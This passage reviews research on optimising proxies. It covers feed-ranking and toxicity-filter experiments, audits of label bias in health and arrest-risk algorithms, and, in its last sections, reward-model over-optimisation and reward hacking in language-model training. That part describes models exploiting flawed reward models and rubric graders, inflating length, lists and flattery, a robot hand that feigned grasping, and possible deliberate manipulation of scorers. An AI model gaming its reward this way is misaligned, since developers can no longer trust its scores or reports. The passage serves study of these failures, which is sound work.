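The largest test of this kind ran from September 2024 to February 2025, across a presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, each of which worked across Facebook, X and Reddit. Three of the five came from a competition judged by experts.

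One alternative moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The last added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

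Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate with about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. They also describe it as similar to the 2.1-degree change on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. Here the gap narrowed partly because people liked their own party less, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

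Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement". This was true on X but not on the other two, although their losses were under half a minute a day. The gain on X suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising engagement. A platform in that position can improve its feed for society without losing engagement, much like the service with spare resources in the earlier models.

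Participants reported slightly worse experiences under these rankings. An index covering meaningful connections, useful information, and content that upset them or seemed bad for the world fell by 0.038 standard deviations. This change is larger than the fall in polarisation, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. The added news and the stereotype-challenging posts accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that more news about the other side may simply be depressing, and concedes that it hardly tested the rankings on users beforehand.

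The ranking that also moved down insults and outrage looks like the best compromise. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening reported experiences. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044, and the other three had smaller effects that were not individually significant. But the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish the five rankings from one another, so this order could easily change in a repeat.

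Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising, because one of the rankings put more news in people's feeds. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. With ten main outcomes registered in advance, one could reach the usual threshold for significance by chance, and the result for polarisation passed that threshold by a smaller margin than those for X and for reported experiences.

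Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Participants were no more likely to drop out under the new rankings than under the usual feed, which helps keep the comparison fair, but those who stayed were unusually patient.

The extension also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to post more constructively. But publishers could also learn to write posts that score well for compassion and are no better in any other way. An experiment that changes only the viewer's feed can't show which would happen.

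### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile content holds people's attention without doing them any good, hiding it should reduce engagement and leave them better off. The experiments only partly support the prediction about engagement, and they provide almost no evidence that people end up better off.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 742 people installed an extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for one of two randomly assigned groups.

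The filter removed any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, about 7% of the total. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, and the number of advertisements people saw there fell by 27%. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

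Cunningham doubted an early version of this study, which estimated that filtering the most toxic 7% of Facebook content cut total consumption by 20%. The later estimates are smaller, and a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people supports the basic finding that toxic content increases engagement. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading more posts of the same kind. People seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that hateful posts made them worse off. Profanity didn't change the amount they wanted, and some people found it entertaining, but clicks rose with toxicity whether or not people minded it.

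People can share fewer toxic posts because they see fewer posts overall. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports another large experiment, attributes most of the fall in toxic sharing to this, and a smaller part to people becoming less inclined to share toxic posts.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial had 100,000 users. The first hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, and cut views of such comments by 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or what they posted.

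Sample size can't explain the difference, because these trials could detect effects less than half as large as the earlier study's overall fall in engagement. Part of the difference is probably that they hid less content. In the first Nextdoor trial, comments reported as offensive made up under 1% of those people viewed. The second used a threshold of 0.7, compared with 0.3 in the earlier study, so it left most mildly hostile posts in place. Neighbours who know each other's names may also argue differently from strangers on Twitter.

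*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people who used it, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms did not change among people in the control group who had a similar amount of content hidden at random, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular.

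The researchers consider a rise in loneliness of 0.34 standard deviations the most likely explanation. People can still learn from a friend's rude post what their friends are arguing about, and a feed without such posts may feel emptier. Consistent with this, the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised around topics.

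This is one study of 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the questions about loneliness were added too late for the first wave's main follow-up survey. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a much larger sample and found no effect on well-being, although its rankings moved toxic posts down or replaced some political posts rather than simply hiding all toxic ones. The smaller study's finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It still shows why a toxicity score is itself only a proxy, because the score measures how rude a post is but not what the post means to someone who knows its author. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them, which their experiment did not test.

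## Audits of systems that predict the wrong outcome

A toxicity filter can work as trained and still remove posts that people value. An audit looks for this kind of mismatch in a system that makes decisions about people. The auditor takes a model in use, or a realistic copy, and obtains a better measure of the true goal than the outcome the model learned to predict. The auditor then checks whether people with the same score have the same results on that measure. For example, if a hospital uses a score to find its sickest patients, Black and white patients with equal scores should be equally ill on average.

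### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used one. They had access, rare for outside auditors, to its inputs, objective and scores, and to the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

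The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on access to care, as the stroke records did, so if Black patients also have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the count suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, and found that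 Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination can still keep insured people from getting care. Accurately predicting cost therefore meant underestimating how ill Black patients were, and predicting it more accurately would not have helped.

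Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, which raised the share to 46.5%. This figure shows how large the disparity was, but it is a poor forecast of the share a corrected algorithm would select. The simulation uses patients' actual health in the following year, which no algorithm could know in advance, and it never replaces a white patient with a sicker white patient.

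Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those of them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### Training on other outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. They changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

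| Outcome the model learned | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice the share of Black patients that the total-cost model did. It was worse at finding expensive patients, but the patients it selected accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost. A health system that wants to prevent emergencies would lose very little by predicting illness instead of total costs. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) makes the general point that when models trained on different outcomes are about equally useful, designers can use the choice of outcome to improve fairness.

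The manufacturer repeated the audit on its own data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new index cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

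Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and their evidence is strong for the selection of patients. The manufacturer broadened the objective without changing the inputs. However, the evidence comes from calculations on past records. These show which patients a new score would select, but not whether those patients would become healthier.

### How more data can make a prediction worse

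*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more data can worsen its predictions of the true outcome when it is trained to predict a proxy for that outcome. Engineers often include all the data they have because they expect the model to ignore whatever doesn't help.

The main example is a risk score for someone the police have just arrested. A judge wants to know whether this person will commit another crime, but courts record only arrests. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Where people live has little effect on how they behave, but heavier policing makes an arrest more likely for any given offence. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has therefore probably committed fewer offences, and is probably less likely to offend again,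 but is more likely to be rearrested because the neighbourhood is still heavily policed.

A model that predicts rearrest from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore give the higher score to the person who is less likely to offend. Including neighbourhood helps the model predict rearrest, but without it the model would give both people the same score, which would be less wrong about their risk of offending.

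#### The condition

Call the true outcome Y, the proxy Y′, the existing inputs X and the additional input Z. Cov(Y, Z | X) is the average covariance between Y and Z among people with the same X. It is positive if people with a higher Z tend to have a higher Y, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a model trained on Y′ predicts Y better without Z if

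Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

A designer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other, or if it has no link to the true outcome. The proof uses mean squared error and assumes that the prediction changes linearly with Z.

Opposite signs are sufficient for harm but not necessary. Under the same assumptions, their theorem implies that

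change in squared error from adding Z = c × [Cov(Y′, Z | X) − 2 × Cov(Y, Z | X)],

where c is the weight the model gives to Z and has the same sign as Cov(Y′, Z | X). An input therefore does harm whenever its link to the true outcome is less than half as strong as its link to the proxy, even if both links point the same way.

The paper's simulation of the arrest example shows how much difference this makes. Each variable has a variance of 1. Neighbourhood and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and the covariance between past and future behaviour, apart from any effect of neighbourhood, is also 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the formulas imply that adding it to the model reduces the squared error for arrests by 12% but increases the error for behaviour by 17%. The model then predicts behaviour less accurately than a guess that everyone is average. As neighbourhood's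 effect on behaviour grows, the signs stop being opposite at a strength of about 0.09, but adding neighbourhood still makes predictions of behaviour worse until the strength reaches about 0.38.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their supplement that more data helps if the proxy equals the true outcome plus an error that is independent of every input. The two covariances are then equal, and the formula gives a change of zero or less. Averaging several signals reduces this same kind of error. Problems arise when the error depends on who people are or where they live, as it does if the police arrest people at different rates in different areas for the same behaviour.

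#### Two case studies

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models for predicting rearrest, using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrest data were real, but nobody knows how many of these people committed another crime, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions.

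Which model better predicted offending depends on how likely people arrested in heavily policed districts were to offend, compared with people of the same age and arrest record arrested elsewhere. The simpler model was better if they were less likely to offend, and the fuller model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The data don't include this difference, so the case study can't show which model a court should use. A designer who compared the models only on rearrests would miss this problem.

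In the other case study, the researchers had a measure of the true outcome. They used the artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitates the hospital's records without exposing patients. They compared two models that predicted future costs. The fuller model used 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simpler model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

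This is good evidence that the effect can occur with realistic data. It doesn't show how much dropping inputs would improve the commercial algorithm, because it already excluded race. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed past costs and all the demographic variables together, so the comparison also doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

### Changing the outcome and adding inputs are different remedies

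To isolate the effect of race, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used the same artificial data to train two models to predict cost, one with race as an input and one without. Under the model without race, white patients went on to cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race removed this difference at the 55th percentile, but it widened the difference in chronic conditions, so that Black patients were even sicker than white patients with the same score. An auditor who had only cost data would have concluded that adding race made the model fairer.

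*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) found the same effect in real patients. It used a national American health survey that asks people whether they have been diagnosed with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar, so predictions could be compared with the true outcome. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses made its predictions of actual diabetes worse. The model had learned that uninsured people have fewer diagnoses, so it rated them as less likely to have diabetes.

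Mikhaeil and colleagues then kept the input and corrected the outcome. Their model treats actual diabetes as a hidden quantity and assumes that uninsured people need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis. They used the outside estimates of undiagnosed diabetes to set the size of this difference. Its predictions were more accurate than those of either ordinary model and closely matched those of a model trained on blood sugar.

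Including insurance status was harmful when the model treated recorded diagnoses as complete, but useful once the model allowed for missing ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in the simulated arrest example. Their corrected model predicted behaviour slightly less well when neighbourhood was removed as an input, and its errors then varied with the level of policing. Dropping inputs is therefore a second-best remedy, suited to designers who know that the outcome is biased but can't correct it.

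The order of the remedies matters. A company that responds to criticism of a narrow metric by collecting more data about each person changes the model's inputs but not the outcome it predicts. If the error in that outcome depends on the added data, collecting them may make the harm worse. The same data are more likely to help if the company first chooses a better outcome to predict. This objection to "use more data" is more specific than the usual worry about privacy, and it applies even if the data are accurate and free.

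### Is the sickest patient the right target?

Predicting chronic conditions fits a care programme's purpose better than predicting medical bills, but chronic conditions are still a proxy for the true goal, which is to find the patients whom the programme will help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. That assumption could easily be false. A patient on a ventilator is extremely ill but can do little with a nurse's advice about medicines, while the same advice might help someone who has just started insulin avoid a crisis.

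Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, compared the two targets in live use. They studied 9,266 people in Washington State on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, who were all in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics contacted patients in order of this risk. From September 2024, another group contacted them in order of how much a model predicted the programme would reduce each patient's visits. Staff did not know which method had produced their ranked lists.

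The two methods agreed on only about a fifth of the top-priority patients. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more practical obstacles, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a medicine. Over four months, the clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the approximately 188 expected from the comparison, a reduction of nearly half. The estimates showed reductions for Black, Hispanic and white patients.

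These results are hard to trust. Managers chose which clinics would switch, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that supplied the programme and the algorithm. Also, only 31% of patients had any contact with the programme. If the benefit came entirely through that contact, the reduction among those patients should have been about three times the overall reduction, but it was only 2.3 times as large. This implies that patients the programme never reached also had fewer visits, which suggests that the two groups of clinics differed in some other way.

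Even if the true effect is much smaller, the low overlap between the lists shows that the choice of outcome can lead a programme to select quite different people. Predicted cost, predicted illness and predicted benefit are all plausible choices. Replacing cost with illness removes a serious bias but doesn't settle who should get the place.

The best outcome to predict can also depend on the decision. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, using a statistic that measures how differently a model learns from each group's data. Among patients at high predicted risk, the racial difference disappeared when chronic conditions replaced total costs. Among lower-risk patients, a difference remained with every outcome. A hospital that found a suitable outcome to predict for automatic enrolment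 would still need to check it for the much larger group of patients it refers to doctors.

### When nobody records the true outcome

All these health audits need a second measure that is better than the first. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least one unbiased measure to detect a biased one, and that it is unclear what an auditor could do without an unbiased measure. In medicine, a blood test can often provide one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample if collecting it for everyone is too expensive. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which inputs do harm.

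For crime, even a small sample is unavailable, because unreported offences leave no record. Mikhaeil and colleagues' correction works in the simulated arrest example because they know how the simulation generates arrests. If they give the model a wrong value for neighbourhood's effect on behaviour, its predictions become less accurate and its errors again vary with the level of policing. Trying many values can show how much the results depend on this assumption, but it cannot identify the true value.

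*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a weaker test for such cases. The auditor chooses several acceptable proxies for the true outcome and one outcome that the model should not be predicting. The model passes if it predicts the proxies clearly better than that other outcome. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

Coston's main example is a model that uses test scores and college grades to predict how law students will do in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, and the forbidden ones were gender and race. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was predicted better than any of the three acceptable outcomes for 91% of students.

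That figure overstates the problem because 93% of the students were white. A model that had learned nothing could give everyone a 93% chance of being white and be nearly right about most of them, while its predictions of above-average grades would be no better than a coin toss. A more convincing measure is the chance that the model ranks a random student with a given characteristic above a random student without it, since this doesn't depend on how common the characteristic is. That chance was 89% for being white, 76% for passing the bar and 63% for good first-year grades. The model's score still separates students by race better than by success, although that could partly reflect unequal schooling before they applied.

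Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, on data from Broward County in Florida. The test did not establish that the score predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was Black or under 25. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, so a slightly larger sample might have reversed it. Coston points out that even a clear pass would have meant little, because rearrest may be a poor measure of crime. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail and so had no chance to reoffend, although courts use the score to help decide whom to release.

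Researchers have audited only a narrow range of systems with a good second measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, Mhasawade and colleagues, and *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) all used the same artificial data, derived from one hospital's patients. Their agreement confirms that the bias in those data is real, but it can't show how common such bias is in hiring, lending or welfare. Label bias is easiest to demonstrate, and to fix, where someone already records a better outcome.

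## Training experiments on language models

Audits can't be completed when nobody records the true outcome. Researchers who train language models can avoid this problem by choosing a stand-in for the true goal, keeping it out of training, and checking the model against it as often as they like.

### How a reward model works

Chatbot developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score answers. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the reward model learns from many such choices. The gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is 73% for a gap of one point and 88% for a gap of two.

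Developers optimise for the scores, which are a proxy for what people want, in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to each question without further training, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

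In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the resulting problems arise from compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into a single score. Very different answers can then get the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. They argue that this also applies to tasks where a program checks the result, because if it checks only the final answer, a lucky guess can score as well as a sound derivation.

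### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early experiment at OpenAI. Paying people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

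The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model's answers had moved from the original ones, using a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. If d is its square root, the gold score is

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

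Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement turns into a loss. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Those predictions are much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

In the best-of-n formula, the gain disappears at exactly twice the distance at which the gold score peaks. In reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Distance grows slowly with the number of samples, so if the gold score peaked when best-of-n chose from 19 answers, it would take about 8,000 to wipe out the gain. A team would have plenty of time to notice the decline if it measured something other than the proxy.

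Normally distributed noise would only have reduced the gains, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it may learn that longer is always better, and training then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons.

Larger reward models raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline that followed. More data did the same once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A language model five times as large gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Penalizing that distance only had the effect of stopping training early, because the penalty did not improve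 the gold score at any given distance.

The added data were more examples of the same judgement, and the gold labels were correct by definition, so the benefit of more data here is not evidence for broadening. Real raters have blind spots, and with more of their ratings the reward model would learn those blind spots more exactly. Gao and colleagues say the main limit of their work is that it leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. As an example of this gap, they cite a robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it were grasping a ball.

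They also calculate what would happen if developers kept collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating an objective. If each new reward model is as good as the last and the distances add up, splitting the training into k stages moves the peak k times further out and makes it k times as high. The gain can't keep growing with k, because the formula fails at very short distances, and the paper doesn't test the prediction.

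### Several reward models in place of one

Because a single reward model can be wrong, developers can train several and combine their scores. This approach, called an *ensemble*, became the most studied remedy. The models all estimate the same objective, so an ensemble should reduce errors caused by noise but do little about anything the training comparisons leave out.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree. They tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

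With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 answers per question. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging did over-optimise with noisy labels, because one member that greatly overrates an answer can pull up the average. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty on moving away from the original model to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

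The labels in these experiments came from a gold model and the noise was random, so the apparent, nearly complete fix may not carry over to human judgments. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons. They ran the long first stage of training, on general text, five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each result. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet two models from different first stages disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

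Ensembles whose members came from different first stages of training did best at choosing among summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored their choices above the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a first stage and 85.3% for single reward models. Diversity among the reward models therefore helped slightly, but it required repeating the most expensive part of training for each one.

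Penalizing disagreement did not prevent other faults, because all five members of the ensemble scored them favorably. When the researchers trained for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50%. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, which avoided errors but left them less informative. The human comparisons showed a slight preference for length, which training exaggerated, but the researchers found no such preference for lists.

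Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain this pattern mathematically. If training perfectly balances the score against a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the original model, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 1% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the reward model overrates those by one point but otherwise scores all answers the same. Training then raises the share of flattering answers to 2.7% when λ is 1 and to 60% when λ is 0.2.

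A large ensemble would remove this effect if some members overrated flattery and others underrated it by as much. If every member overrates it by a point, the figure stays at 60% no matter how many members there are. The paper proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the members' average rating would produce, including any bias they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles, but the proof is consistent with what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

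Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, so a reward model can fit the choices perfectly and still be badly wrong about the size of the difference. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer would provide a new kind of signal, which adding another reward model would not.

#### Who judges the judges?

The choice of gold model can change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxy. They found more over-optimisation when they used a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. A gold model related to the proxy can share its errors and so fail to detect over-optimisation, which means laboratory figures may well understate the problem. In the OpenAI experiment, all the reward models were built on the same family of language models.

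The experiments are also small and short. Coste and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, mostly for 3,000 steps, so their finding of "no over-optimisation" applies only within that range. The models of 2022 could not deliberately manipulate whatever scored them, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

### Adding rewards and capping them

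Rewarding several qualities at once is a more direct test of adding objectives, and the results depend on which qualities are rewarded. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer legal questions, using a reward that combined case citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

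After training, only 11% of the model's responses ended with a proper "yes" or "no", down from 90% before. This may partly be an accident of the set-up, since the researchers rewarded longer responses but cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the end of training, a typical response reached that limit before giving an answer. On the 35 or so questions that the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, so it had probably not forgotten any law.

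No sensible developer would use this reward, but it shows that three objectives protect correctness no better than one if they all ignore it. The weights also predicted the outcome poorly. Length had the smallest weight of the three but changed the most, presumably because it was the easiest to increase.

Developers can also add a term to correct a known fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and found the same rise and fall, with the same formula. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

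A designer can maximize one reward while requiring the others to stay above set minimums, instead of adding them all together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as a widely studied way to handle conflicting goals.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training a model to raise each reward only as far as its "proxy point", beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method in practice. The researchers trained models against a reward model without restraint, plotted the results against a gold model, repeated this several times and took the most conservative turning point. They then trained a new model to reach that score while staying close to the original.

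This is a practical form of the early stopping that Marklund and colleagues proved can work. Finding the stopping point requires training past it and scoring the results with a gold model. The gold model is easy to consult in a laboratory, but a company would need people to judge deliberately over-trained models, and would probably need new judgements whenever it changed a reward.

### Rubrics: dozens of objectives per question

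More recent work goes about as far as anyone has in adding objectives. It breaks the score into parts that people can read. A *rubric* lists weighted criteria for a good answer to one particular question, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the answer meets the first two criteria, the reward is 0.8.

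In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested rubric-based training on medical and scientific questions. The questions they analysed had an average of about 26 criteria each. They trained the same model with a weak, cheap grader and with a strong one, and then three leading models from different companies judged the answers. This design distinguishes a grader that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that is incomplete.

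The model could easily get undeserved credit from the weak grader. The three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader newly credited early in the medical training, and 65% by the end. The grader's typical mistake was to accept an answer that covered only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic. Between steps 200 and 450, the model lost a quarter of its gain on a separate medical test. With the strong grader, the judges rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited criteria, and the share didn't grow.

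A better grader fixed much of the first fault but couldn't fix the second. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 86% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

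The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% went to avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 52% to 50%. Listing what a good answer about chest pain should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a rubric with 26 criteria can miss the same faults as one with three.

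Mahmoud and colleagues call this explanation correlational because they didn't rebalance the weights to see whether quality recovered. They also trained each version only once and used language models for both evaluations. A model judging without a rubric may be biased, for example toward short answers, although that would not easily explain the lower marks for factual correctness.

The researchers found a warning sign for the weak grader that takes little computation. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the judges' scores peaked, while the grader's own score rose almost to the end. Developers could use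 this measure to decide when to stop training, but because it depends on the rubric, it presumably can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

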